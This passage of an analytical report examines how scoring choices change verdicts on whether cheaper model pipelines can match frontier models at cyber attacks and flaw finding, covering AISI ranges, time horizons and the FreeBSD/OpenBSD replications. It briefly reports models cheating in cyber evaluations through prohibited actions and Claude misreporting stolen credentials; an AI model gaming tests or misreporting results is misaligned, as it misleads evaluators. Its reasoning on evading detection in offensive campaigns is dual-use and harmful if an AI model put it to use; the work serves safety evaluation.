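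An attacker can also spread some costs across many targets. Suppose finding a weakness that many companies share costs $10,000 with a pipeline and $1,000 with a strong model, and each use of the weakness then costs $5 and always works. For ten victims, the cost per success is $1,005 with the pipeline and $105 with the strong model. For 1,000 victims, it is $15 and $6. The larger the campaign, the less the pipeline's higher search cost adds to each success.

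In November 2025, Anthropic described an espionage campaign in which attackers used its model Claude against about 30 organisations and succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work and that people were needed at perhaps four to six important decision points per campaign. Claude also made errors, such as reporting login details that didn't work and presenting public information as secret.

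The all-success rate is clearly the wrong measure for this campaign, because it would count the whole campaign as a failure. The errors still add to the cost, because someone has to check what the AI claims to have obtained. Without the number of attempts per target or the total cost, nobody can calculate the cost per success. The campaign relied on a leading model and human direction, so it is no evidence that weaker models could have done the same.

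### One defended target

Against a closely watched target, the pipeline loses most of what it gains from cheap retries. In the running example, the pipeline succeeds on 5% of attempts and the strong baseline on 60%. With three attempts, the chance of at least one success is 14% for the pipeline and 94% for the baseline. If each attempt has a chance d of ending the series, the chance of ever succeeding is at most p/(p + d), where p is the success rate per attempt, however much the operator can spend.

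Detection also weakens the advantage of checking each stage. A weaker model can repeat a stage until its output passes, but on a live network each failure might alert someone. Suppose each run of a stage succeeds with chance q, the checker is perfect, and defenders notice a failed run with chance m and stop the attack. By the same reasoning that gives p/(p + d), the chance of completing all five stages of a task is:

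(q / (q + (1 − q) × m))^5

The table compares a weaker model that succeeds at each stage half the time with a stronger one that succeeds 90% of the time.

| Chance that a failed stage run stops the attack | Weaker model completes the task | Stronger model completes the task |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 62% | 95% |
| 30% | 27% | 85% |
| 50% | 13% | 76% |

With no risk of detection, the two models are equally reliable if the operator can retry enough times. With a 30% risk, the stronger model is about three times as likely to finish. The calculation assumes that every stage happens on the target's network. Retries don't risk detection at stages the operator can complete elsewhere, so a pipeline that does most of its work away from the target might be only slightly less likely to finish.

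Staying hidden is only one reason a whole operation is harder than its parts. In the SOLVE+ example, no step scores above 3.4 on a scale where anything up to 3.9 is easy enough for a newcomer to security research. The whole operation scores 5.4, in the medium range. About 0.8 of that comes from planning and coordination, which Irregular scores once for the entire operation, and the rest comes from combining the steps. These scores are encouraging for someone hoping to divide the work among weaker models. But they are expert judgements of difficulty for people, and different steps may be hard for models.

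### Results from simulated networks

AISI tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model attempts an attack from start to finish. One of these, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports May results for a newer version, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes the second of its two ranges as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

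In December, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a harder range with stronger security controls and no planted route to success. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the two OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed. An infrastructure fault cut one run short.

| Range | Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
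| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Ten attempts at The Last Ones are too few to establish that the newer version of Mythos Preview is better at it, since the 95% confidence interval is roughly 7% to 65% for 3 successes in 10 and 26% to 88% for 6 in 10. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which the April version could not do, and this is stronger evidence of improvement. Even if a system succeeds in 12 out of 12 runs, its true success rate could, at 95% confidence, be as low as about 78%, and at that rate it would complete ten attacks in a row only about 8% of the time.

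A failed attempt can also complete many of the steps. Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps in April, so its seven failures must have averaged about 18. A real intruder who got that far might already have done damage, which a count of completed attacks wouldn't include.

The two earlier ranges had no active defenders, gave the models a foothold in the network, and imposed no penalty for setting off alerts. Every attempt used a single strong model rather than a pipeline. These results therefore estimate p for the strong baseline when d is zero. Zero Energy was closer to a real company's network, but Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that the range had automated protection on its machines but no security team. AISI had also turned off the models' safeguards, and a configuration mistake gave them more access at the start than intended.

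Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says the results are no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But Help Net Security reports that he also thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. Both views seem right, because an attacker with many targets needs only some of them to have poor defences, an advantage that an attacker with a single target lacks.

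The perfect scores also come from a single network. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the same model solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real systems, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It left 140 unsolved, so a tester can't assume that a model with a perfect record on one range would succeed against a given target.

### Days without supervision

Suppose an AI system makes a fatal error in 2% of the hours it runs, and nobody is there to restart it. The chance that it lasts 100 hours is 0.98^100, or about 13%. Its success rate over one hour is 98%, which sounds reliable but is far too low for a 100-hour campaign.

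Recovery can make a system much more likely to complete a long run. If the system notices and repairs 80% of these errors, the rate of fatal errors falls to 0.4% an hour, and 67% of runs last 100 hours. If it repairs 95%, about 90% of runs last that long. The all-success rate treats every failure as if it ended the campaign, so it is too strict for a system that can recover.

A person can also make up for poor reliability with very little work. If the system had no automatic recovery, someone who checked it once a day and restarted it if it had stopped would keep it running about 78% of the time. An experiment that allows occasional human help is therefore a poor test of unattended operation, even if the AI does nearly all the work.

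Evidence on how long AI systems can work usually comes from time horizons. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa and colleagues timed people on a range of tasks and fitted a curve to each model's success rate as the tasks got longer. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time, and its 80% time horizon is the length at which the predicted success rate is 80%. Task length is the time a person needs, not how long the model runs.

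On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% time horizon of only 27 minutes. The 50% horizon is the relevant measure for a task where one success in two attempts is enough. A campaign that has to complete many tasks in a row needs more than 80% reliability on each, because ten tasks at 80% each would all succeed only 11% of the time.

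The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for such results in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He suggested that an AI agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, again measured in human time. Its 50% time horizon, H, is then like the half-life of a radioactive substance, and its chance of success on a task of length t is:

0.5^(t/H)

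If the failure rate is constant, the 80% horizon should be 0.32 × H, or about a third of the 50% horizon, H. For Opus 4.5, H is 289 minutes, so the 80% horizon should be about 93 minutes. METR's figure was 27 minutes, so the model was much less reliable on short tasks than a constant failure rate would imply.

On long tasks, the error is in the opposite direction. A METR-style curve through Opus 4.5's 50% and 80% horizons gives it a 33% chance of success on a 16-hour task, while Ord's formula gives 10%. These figures are rough, since the 95% confidence interval for the 50% horizon ran from under two hours to more than 20. But other models also departed from Ord's prediction. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, compared with about three times in Ord's model.

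*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) describes later work that allows the failure rate to change during a task. It models the chance of success as exp(−(t/s)^κ), where s sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if κ is 1 and falls over time if κ is lower. Hamilton found values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models, which would make the 80% horizon 3.5 to 6.6 times shorter than the 50% horizon. These ratios fit Kwa and colleagues' results better, though the gap for Opus 4.5 was nearly elevenfold. Ord himself concluded in 2026 that failure rates probably decline as a task goes on.

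If the failure rate fell during a single run, a system that had survived its first day would be more likely to survive the second. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* argues that time-horizon curves can't show this, because differences between tasks can produce the same pattern. For example, suppose a system has a 20% chance of failing each hour in half of all networks and a 1% chance in the other half. Across all runs, 10.5% fail in the first hour, but only about 3% of the survivors fail in the eleventh, because most of the runs in the difficult networks have already ended. The failure rate in each kind of network stays the same throughout. The paper argues that repeated runs of the same task can distinguish the two explanations.

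Time horizons also depend on the kind of work. METR (2026) reports that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that required models to use a computer visually than for software and research tasks, so a horizon for software doesn't transfer directly to a cyber campaign. AISI has measured horizons on cyber tasks, and estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, would succeed 80% of the time on those that take an expert 16 minutes.

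These tests are too easy for newer models. METR has replaced its original task set with one that has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14 (METR, 2026). In AISI's cyber tests, Mythos Preview completed all six tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt, even with the token limit, so those results can't establish a meaningful upper limit on reliability.

The Zero Energy runs give some direct evidence about longer operation. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours per success. If that length is typical, its 11 runs add up to about 470 hours without a fatal error. The chance of this at a fatal error rate of 2% an hour would be about one in 13,000, so the true rate on this range was almost certainly much lower. The 95% upper confidence bound is roughly 0.6% an hour, and at that rate only about half of runs would last 100 hours. No one was trying to interrupt these runs.

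### Where weaker models get stuck

In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, two models that anyone can download attempted The Last Ones. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps on average and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but a 100-million-token run cost $1.19, compared with about $85 for Opus 4.6. An attacker could make about 71 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus.

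How useful those attempts would be depends on why the weaker models stall. AISI says its results can't show whether the models lack the skill for a particular step or lose track of a long plan. If a skill is missing, all 71 attempts will fail at the same step, whereas dividing the task might solve much of the problem if the model is losing track. Using the milestone method to start the model at the step where it usually stalls could show which explanation is right.

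Some evidence points to missing skills. The US standards institute NIST found that Kimi K3, an open model, never achieved the most serious kind of result in 41 samples on one set of cyber tasks. The most capable models achieved it in 20 of 41 on average. A pipeline built from Kimi K3 would probably struggle with any task that needed that result.

Weaker models may also catch up without any decomposition. AISI estimates that the best open models trail leading closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capability, and Haigh expects open models comparable to the Astra models during 2027. For cyber attacks, a successful pipeline might therefore matter mainly because it gives attackers a capability several months early. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) covers the July 2026 incident in which many OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Because OpenAI is a frontier developer,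 the incident does not show that weaker models suffice.

### What would count as matching the strong model?

For attacks on many weak targets, the pipeline's cost per success would have to be close to the strong baseline's across a varied sample of targets, because repeated attempts at one network can't show how many others are vulnerable. On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra had a median cost of $168 per success, so a pipeline that cost $5 per attempt could match it by succeeding only 3% of the time. But if each attempt also needed an hour of an expert's attention, a success would take about 33 hours of skilled work, and the campaign could no longer grow just by spending more on computing.

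Against one defended target, the pipeline would have to succeed about as often as the baseline within the first few attempts, on a range where defenders can detect and stop an attack. AISI plans to add active monitoring and real-time incident response to its ranges. Until testers have such ranges, they can at least count the alerts each system sets off, including alerts from failed stages it later repeats. They also need to check how each system succeeded. AISI found that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat in its cyber evaluations, Axios reported, for example by taking prohibited actions. A success that relied on a prohibited shortcut through the test software would be a false positive, because the shortcut wouldn't exist on a real target.

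A test of long unattended operation would have to run the pipeline for as long as the campaign it is meant to represent, without anyone repairing it. To show with 95% confidence that at least 90% of runs last 100 hours, testers would need 29 runs of that length with no fatal errors. At GPT-6.2 Astra's cost of about $11 an hour, that would come to roughly $32,000, which a government institute or a large AI company could afford. Testers could learn more from fewer runs by introducing faults, such as a lost connection or a false report from an earlier stage, and recording how often each system recovers.

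A pipeline might do better than a strong model in a long campaign, because ordinary software can restart a failed stage from saved work. But a long campaign also needs more handoffs. At the 3.5% loss per handoff in the bookkeeping experiment, a campaign with 50 handoffs would have only a 17% chance of completing them all. Raising that chance to 90% would require cutting the loss to about 0.2% per handoff.

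## How did the choice of measure change the verdict on small models finding software flaws?

When Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it described some of the software flaws the model had found. Two of them became test cases: a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD and a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, both free operating systems. Security companies gave the same code to cheaper models. Some concluded that small models could find the same flaws and others concluded that they couldn't, partly because the companies counted different things as success.

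Anthropic had itself already divided up the work. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Claude first ranked each project's files by how likely they were to contain flaws. Separate copies of Mythos Preview then examined different files, running the program to check suspected flaws, and a final copy reviewed the reports.

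The OpenBSD flaw was found in a search of about a thousand runs that cost just under $20,000 in total. The run that found it cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known in advance which run that would be. For someone who wanted only that flaw, the cost per success would have been roughly 400 times that run's cost, based on these rounded figures, although the search also produced several dozen other findings.

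The runs covered different files, so one in a thousand is not the model's success rate on the file with the flaw. None of the later experiments ran Mythos Preview, so they show how well other models did but not whether those models match Mythos Preview when given the same number of attempts.

### Eight models out of eight

AISLE, which sells AI software for finding and repairing flaws, ran the best-known test. Its founder, Stanislav Fort, gave eight small or cheap models the FreeBSD function that contains the flaw, with a short explanation of what the function does and where its input comes from. Each model answered once, without tools. All eight reported the flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time.

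A tool that reported a flaw in every function would also have scored eight out of eight. After a reader noticed that one of the models still reported a flaw in the repaired function, Fort ran the models three times on each version. The six models with a full set of results all found the flaw in every run on the faulty version, but three of them also raised a false alarm in every run on the repaired one. Only GPT-OSS-120b, an open model, raised no false alarms. The six models raised 12 false alarms in 18 runs on the repaired version.

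At those rates, almost every alarm in a large search would be false. Suppose one function in 1,000 has a serious flaw, and a model flags every faulty function and two thirds of the sound ones. Only about one alarm in 667 would be real. Even if the model flagged just 1% of sound functions, only about one alarm in 11 would be real. The false alarm rate on ordinary code is probably well below two thirds, because a repaired function looks much like the faulty one, and Fort thinks his prompt may have encouraged the models to report something.

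The OpenBSD flaw was harder. GPT-OSS-120b explained it fully, another open model explained part of it, and the other six failed to explain it. Fort had given the models a hint about what to consider, and he describes their results as an upper limit on how they would do in an unaided search.

Commentators mostly repeated the results that counted any success. Schneier on Security said that AISLE had replicated many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper models. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* opened by claiming that small open models could reproduce most of the analyses, though it reported the false alarms further down. Fort had tested two of the flaws, and only one model in eight fully explained the harder one.

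### Whole files instead of one function

In *System Over Model*, Fort then tested whether models could find the FreeBSD flaw without being pointed to the function. He built a simple scanner that sends each file through three stages. A model summarizes the file, uses the summary to look for flaws, and then reviews each finding several times, during which it can search the rest of the code. Six models each scanned the 1,653-line file three times before the repair and three times after it.

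| Model | Runs that found the flaw | Runs that raised no false alarm after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Every model found the flaw at least once, but only two found it every time. One of those two, GPT-5.4, is not a small model. The average success rate per attempt was 72%.

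Three of the models also took part in the repeated test on the isolated function, where they found the flaw in nine of nine runs and raised four false alarms in nine. With the scanner they found it in six of nine and raised one false alarm. The scanner therefore seems to have made the models raise fewer false alarms about this flaw but miss it more often, although the numbers are tiny. Fort counted only alarms about this particular flaw, so a run could report other, nonexistent flaws in the same file and still get a perfect score.

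Running the scanner again can recover a missed flaw. If a model finds a given flaw in two thirds of its scans, and the scans are independent, three scans have a 96% chance of finding it at least once. But a user who relies on this any-success rate has to check everything that any of the scans reported, including the extra false positives. Keeping only findings that appear in at least two scans would shorten the list, but the real flaw would be on it only 74% of the time. Requiring all three scans to agree would cut that to 30%.

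Fort also ran the scanner over the whole FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system, with about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines of code. Hundreds of findings passed the scanner's own review. He sorted them by the scanner's confidence and examined the top 30 to 40 more closely. Several were real flaws that nobody had reported, and a FreeBSD maintainer had confirmed at least one by the time Fort published. Finding unreported flaws is better evidence than rediscovering a published one, because the answer could not have influenced the models' training or their prompts.

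All of this, including a scan of OpenBSD and the tests of the six models, cost less than $100 in model fees, not counting the human review. If an expert charging $100 an hour had spent one hour on each of 35 findings, the review would have cost $3,500, more than 35 times the model fees. Fort also used AI coding assistants for the review but doesn't say which models they ran on. If they ran on a leading model, small models did only part of the work.

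Fort tried the scanner on 15 flaws that AISLE had previously found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and it reliably detected only a handful. He reports detailed results for one, which he chose because the scanner did best on it. His scanner results don't include the OpenBSD flaw that most of the models had failed to explain.

### Eight runs, several scores

Semgrep, which sells software for finding flaws in code, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), Semgrep simply asked five models, three of them leading commercial ones, to find the vulnerability in a file. The models made eight attempts at each of the two flaws. Semgrep reports that no model found either flaw without extremely revealing hints.

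For a full success on the FreeBSD flaw, a model had to name the right function as its main finding and give a particular technical detail. A model that named the right function but gave a different relevant detail got partial credit. Semgrep separately recorded cases where a model named the function only as a secondary finding. These distinctions greatly affect the comparison between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's leading public model at the time.

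| What counts as success on the whole FreeBSD file | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Full success | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| At least partial credit | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Right function mentioned anywhere | 2 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 tie under the strict definition, GPT-5.4 is better if partial credit counts, and Opus 4.6 is far better if any mention of the right function counts. A mention could be enough for someone who plans to check every function on the list, but it would be little use to someone who reads only the main finding.

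The number of attempts also changes the score. If partial credit counts, GPT-5.4 succeeded in two of its eight runs, or 25%. Its estimated chance of at least one success in four attempts is then 79%, and its estimated chance of succeeding in both of two attempts is 3.6%. Under the strict definition, all three figures are zero. The same eight runs can therefore support the claim that GPT-5.4 will probably find the flaw within a few attempts, that it is very unreliable, or that it can't find the flaw at all.

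Eight runs are too few to settle which claim is closest. With two successes in eight, the 95% confidence interval for the per-attempt success rate is about 3% to 65%, so the chance of at least one success in four attempts could be from 12% to almost 99%.

How the pipeline used the model probably mattered too. With AISLE's scanner, GPT-5.4 found the FreeBSD flaw in all three runs. Semgrep gave GPT-5.4 a plain request, while AISLE's prompts included examples of common flaws and its scanner reviewed each finding several times. AISLE's requirement was also looser, since the flaw only had to be among the findings that survived.

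A similar gap appeared with the OpenBSD flaw. Opus 4.6 missed it in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file attempts. Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* describes a standard workflow that splits the code into chunks before a model reviews it. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.6 found the flaw in all three attempts with this workflow. GPT-5.4 missed it all three times. The Decoder fairly presented this as a second study undermining the case for Mythos Preview's uniqueness, but the result is not evidence about small models because both of Vidoc's models were leading commercial ones.

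Vidoc's approach cost up to $30 a file. At that price, scanning all 35,000 files of the FreeBSD kernel could cost about $1 million, so its users would need a cheap way to choose which files to scan. AISLE's scanner was cheap enough to use without choosing files first.

Semgrep's tables also give a reason to use more than one model. On the FreeBSD file, Opus 4.6 mentioned the right function in seven of eight runs and Qwen 3.6-plus in one of eight. On the OpenBSD file, Opus 4.6 never mentioned it and Qwen 3.6-plus always did. At these rates, if a user ran each model once, there would be about an 89% chance that at least one would mention the right function in the FreeBSD file, and one would always mention it in the OpenBSD file. The user would also have to check both models' mistakes.

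### Who isolated the code?

Critics objected that AISLE had already done the hardest part by choosing which function the models would examine. Semgrep compares this to pulling the needle out of the haystack, and argues that rediscovering a known flaw means little unless the tester also reports the number of false positives. In a decomposition experiment, the objection about choosing the function becomes a question of how much of the work the divider does.

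Semgrep measured how much this help matters by giving the same models only the function with the FreeBSD flaw. The table counts the runs that earned at least partial credit. It leaves out DeepSeek R1 because Semgrep's text and tables give different results for it.

| Model | Whole file | Single function |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
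| Qwen 3.6-plus | 0 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

For three of the four models, isolating the function raised the success rate from between 0% and 25% to at least 75%. Gemini named the function as faulty every time but never gave a detail that earned credit. Choosing which code to show the models clearly helped a lot, at least compared with simply asking them to look through the file.

Fort originally replied that a good system would isolate the relevant code automatically, so his test showed what a model could do inside such a system. He developed this argument in a later article, *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, where he compares finding flaws to searching a building, which many competent searchers can cover as well as one genius who guesses where to look. He adds that Mythos Preview also had software around it that ranked the files and filtered the results.

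The comparison with Anthropic's process is partly fair. Mythos Preview did not search a whole operating system at once, so it is reasonable to test a small model on one file at a time. But in Anthropic's process, a Claude model did the ranking, and nobody who knew where the flaws were took part. In AISLE's first test, a person selected a single function after Anthropic had published the answer.

AISLE's scanner is a better reply than the argument because it examines every file and nobody has to choose one. It handles each file separately, so adding files shouldn't change its chance of detecting a flaw in any of them. But more files produce more findings, which can push a real flaw down the ranking. A user who checks only the top 35 findings will miss a real flaw ranked 200th. Fort reports how often the scanner detected the FreeBSD flaw in its file, but not where the flaw would have ranked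 in a scan of the whole kernel, and a searcher would need both to estimate the chance of success.

### An independent attempt, and 29 false positives

clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested* describes an attempt to repeat AISLE's result with models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. The researcher ran AISLE's scanner on the part of FreeBSD that contains the flaw, about 50 files and 20,000 lines, once with Gemma 4 31B and once with GPT-OSS-20B.

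Both runs missed the flaw, for different reasons. Gemma analyzed the right function but dismissed the problem based on a safety check that the code didn't contain. GPT-OSS-20B initially reported the flaw, but only one of its three reviews rated it valid, so the scanner discarded it. A tester who stopped there would have recorded no successes in two attempts.

When clearbluejar had Gemma scan the file 17 more times, it found the flaw every time. GPT-OSS-20B kept the finding in 11 of 14 repeated reviews (79%). Gemma's first miss seems to have been bad luck, since it was the only one in 18 scans. The repeats covered only the stage that had gone wrong, though, so neither figure is a success rate for the whole pipeline. For GPT-OSS-20B, the 79% would have to be multiplied by the chance that its scan reports the flaw in the first place.

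A single run also made one model look worse than it was. Clearbluejar gave five small models the faulty code and the repaired code, and only Gemma 4 31B failed to tell them apart. In six more runs on the repaired code, it got the answer right every time.

False positives were a more persistent problem than misses. The first Gemma run narrowed 157 possible flaws to 30 findings that it marked as valid. Clearbluejar checked all 30 against the code and found that one was a real defect, though not the flaw in question, and the other 29 were false positives. GPT-OSS-20B's run ended with 21 findings, which clearbluejar reports were also mostly noise.

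A high any-success rate is of limited use when each scan also returns many false positives. Suppose the model finds the flaw in every scan but also returns 29 false positives, and an expert needs half an hour to check each finding. Identifying the real flaw could then take up to 15 hours. All of clearbluejar's model use, including repeats and dead ends, cost about $12, so at almost any wage the checking would cost far more than the models.

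Clearbluejar then added a stage in which the same model checks whether an attacker could trigger each finding. This cut Gemma's list from 30 findings to 5 and GPT-OSS-20B's from 21 to 4. If each finding took half an hour to check, the checking time for Gemma's list would fall from 15 hours to two and a half. The filter greatly reduced the likely cost per success, though it didn't make the model better at spotting flaws.

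A filter can also discard real flaws. To test this, clearbluejar gave it the known FreeBSD flaw five times, and it kept the flaw every time. But with only five runs, the true rate at which it keeps this flaw could still be as low as about 48%, and the test didn't cover any other flaws. Someone still had to check the remaining findings by hand.

Anthropic had a much better checker than AISLE did. It was looking for flaws that cause memory errors, which existing software can detect when a program runs. Carlini and colleagues report that this software separates real flaws from imaginary ones so well that all 112 flaws Opus 4.6 had previously reported in the Firefox browser were genuine. AISLE's scanner never ran the code, so some of the difference in false positives may come from the checker and not from the size of the model. But a model can use this kind of checker only if it can produce an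 input that triggers the flaw, and none of these experiments tested how often small models can do so.

Mythos Preview also raised false alarms. In a search of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, it listed five flaws as confirmed. According to Fort, the maintainers found that one was a minor security flaw, one was an ordinary bug and three were false positives. One real security flaw in five is a better rate than one real defect in 30, but the numbers are small and the programs are different.

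### The verdict under each measure

Someone reporting these experiments could support almost any conclusion by choosing a suitable measure. The table shows results for the FreeBSD flaw, except in the last two rows, which cover wider searches.

| Measure | Result | Verdict it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Any success, isolated function | 8 of 8 models | Small models can find the flaw |
| Right in every run, isolated function before and after repair | 1 of 6 models | Most small models can't tell faulty code from sound code |
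| Any success in three runs, whole file, AISLE's scanner | 6 of 6 models | Small models can find the flaw with the right software |
| Success in all three runs, whole file, AISLE's scanner | 2 of 6 models | Most small models are unreliable |
| Full success, whole file, Semgrep's simple request | No model in eight runs | Even leading public models can't find the flaw |
| Share of findings that were real, before the extra filter | 1 of 30 | Small models create too much checking |
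| Model fees for all of AISLE's scans and tests | Under $100 | Searching with small models is very cheap |

The best measure depends on who is searching. An attacker may need only one real flaw and can test possible flaws on a private copy of the software, where a failure alerts nobody. The any-success rate is therefore more relevant here than it is against a closely watched network, as long as the attacker has the resources to check the findings. The most useful figure for such an attacker is the cost per real flaw, including the cost of checking, which none of the experiments published.

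A defender needs to find and repair as many of a program's flaws as possible before attackers find them. If a scanner finds each of ten flaws two thirds of the time, it will find at least one in almost every scan, which could be enough for an attacker. But it will find all ten in only about 2% of scans, which could leave a defender exposed.

AISLE later argued from another measure, the number of flaws that software projects publicly credit to each team. In *AISLE matches Anthropic Mythos on FreeBSD zero-days*, Fort counts three FreeBSD flaws each for AISLE and Anthropic. One of Anthropic's three dates from late March, and without it AISLE would lead three to two. Replying to critics on a forum, Fort added that AISLE had found six more flaws in curl after Mythos Preview had searched it.

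The software's maintainers confirmed these flaws, so they aren't false positives. But the counts don't show how many attempts either team made, how much it spent or how much its staff contributed. A team could get a higher count just by searching for longer. AISLE's figures also come from its full commercial system, which may perform much better than the simple scanner it published.

AISLE, Semgrep, Clearbluejar and Anthropic all had commercial reasons to prefer their conclusions. AISLE sells a system built around other companies' models, so it benefits if customers believe that the system matters more than the model. AISLE's *The Sovereign AI Vulnerability Management Platform* advertises finding flaws ten times more cost-efficiently than Mythos. Semgrep recommends using conventional software to pick out suspicious code before a model examines it, which is close to what it sells, and it admits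 that this result was "not unwelcome". Clearbluejar sells a course that teaches the method used in the replication. Anthropic benefits if people believe that its model is exceptional.

These interests are a reason to look at the counts before the headlines. AISLE, Semgrep and clearbluejar all published material that lets other people inspect or repeat their tests. Anthropic's claims were harder to check when it made them, because over 99% of the flaws it had found had not yet been fixed and it couldn't safely describe them.

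### No test covered a complete attack

An attacker who finds a flaw still has to turn it into a working method of breaking in, which security researchers call an exploit. AISLE asked models to describe how an attacker might use the FreeBSD flaw but didn't test whether their ideas worked. Semgrep and clearbluejar tested only whether models could find flaws.

Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview largely because of what it could do after finding a flaw. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that they were most concerned about the model's ability to build complete attacks from the flaws it found. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, also treats finding flaws and exploiting them as separate questions.

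Carlini and colleagues report that Opus 4.6 produced working exploits for flaws in Firefox only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment. Both models could do the task if one success is enough, but Mythos Preview succeeded about 90 times as often. Opus 4.6 was much larger than most of the models in AISLE's tests, so small models might well have done worse. Anthropic ran this comparison itself. It also tested single models, and a pipeline that divided the work might have narrowed the gap.

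Fort doesn't claim that AISLE matches Mythos Preview at building exploits. He argues that this ability matters less to defenders, who can repair a flaw without knowing how to attack it. That is a good reason for a defender to use a cheap scanner. But a restriction on Mythos Preview is meant to hinder attackers, and a pipeline that finds the same flaws gets around the restriction only if the pipeline or its user can also complete the rest of the attack.

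## What do published evaluations report, and what should a decomposition experiment report?

AI developers face the same choices about attempts and scoring when they test their own models, and they publish the results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. A 2025 review by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, noted that OpenAI's measure varied by subject. OpenAI reported the any-success rate over 12 attempts (pass@12) for cyber tasks and often the per-attempt rate for AI research tasks. For multiple-choice biology questions, it scored the most common of 32 answers. Anthropic used pass@30 for cyber tasks and pass@5 for some long virology questions. The review found no mention of repeated attempts in Google DeepMind's reports.

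Scores based on different numbers of attempts are hard to compare. A system that succeeds in 5% of independent attempts has a 46% chance of at least one success in 12 attempts and a 79% chance in 30, so two developers could publish very different scores for the same ability.

### Scoring the most common answer

A majority score counts only the most common answer among repeated runs. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the tester asks it 32 times, breaking ties at random. A model that is right 60% of the time will have the right majority answer about 87% of the time, compared with about 13% for a model that is right 40% of the time. Majority voting therefore widens the gap between the two models from 20 points to about 74.

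The any-success rate would be useless for these questions, because 32 random guesses among four options would include at least one correct answer 99.99% of the time.

Majority scoring suits a person who can't check a model's answers and so acts on the most common one. Many novices attempting a biological attack would do this.

A pipeline could do very badly on one of the two scores and very well on the other. If it gives the right answer 10% of the time and usually makes the same mistake otherwise, its majority score is close to zero, but its any-success rate over 32 answers is 97%.

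### What newer system cards report

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) still uses different measures for different subjects. The table covers the card's main types of test. A dash means the card's text gives no figure.

| Test | What OpenAI reports | Attempts per task | Tasks | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology: four tests of laboratory knowledge | Share of questions right | – | 60 to 322 questions each | – |
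| Cyber: known flaws in a browser component (ExploitBench) | Best result or combined progress | 5 | 41 | – |
| Cyber: analysing programs without their source code (SRE-Bench) | pass@1 and pass@4 | 4 | 262 | Total tokens over the four attempts |
| Cyber: building attacks from known flaws (ExploitGym) | Success rate by tokens used | – | 869 | Token limit, no time limit |
| Cyber: a real browser and operating system | Whether the model succeeded | – | 2 | Up to 64 helper agents |
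| AI research: finding bugs in past experiments | Share of bugs solved | – | 41 | – |
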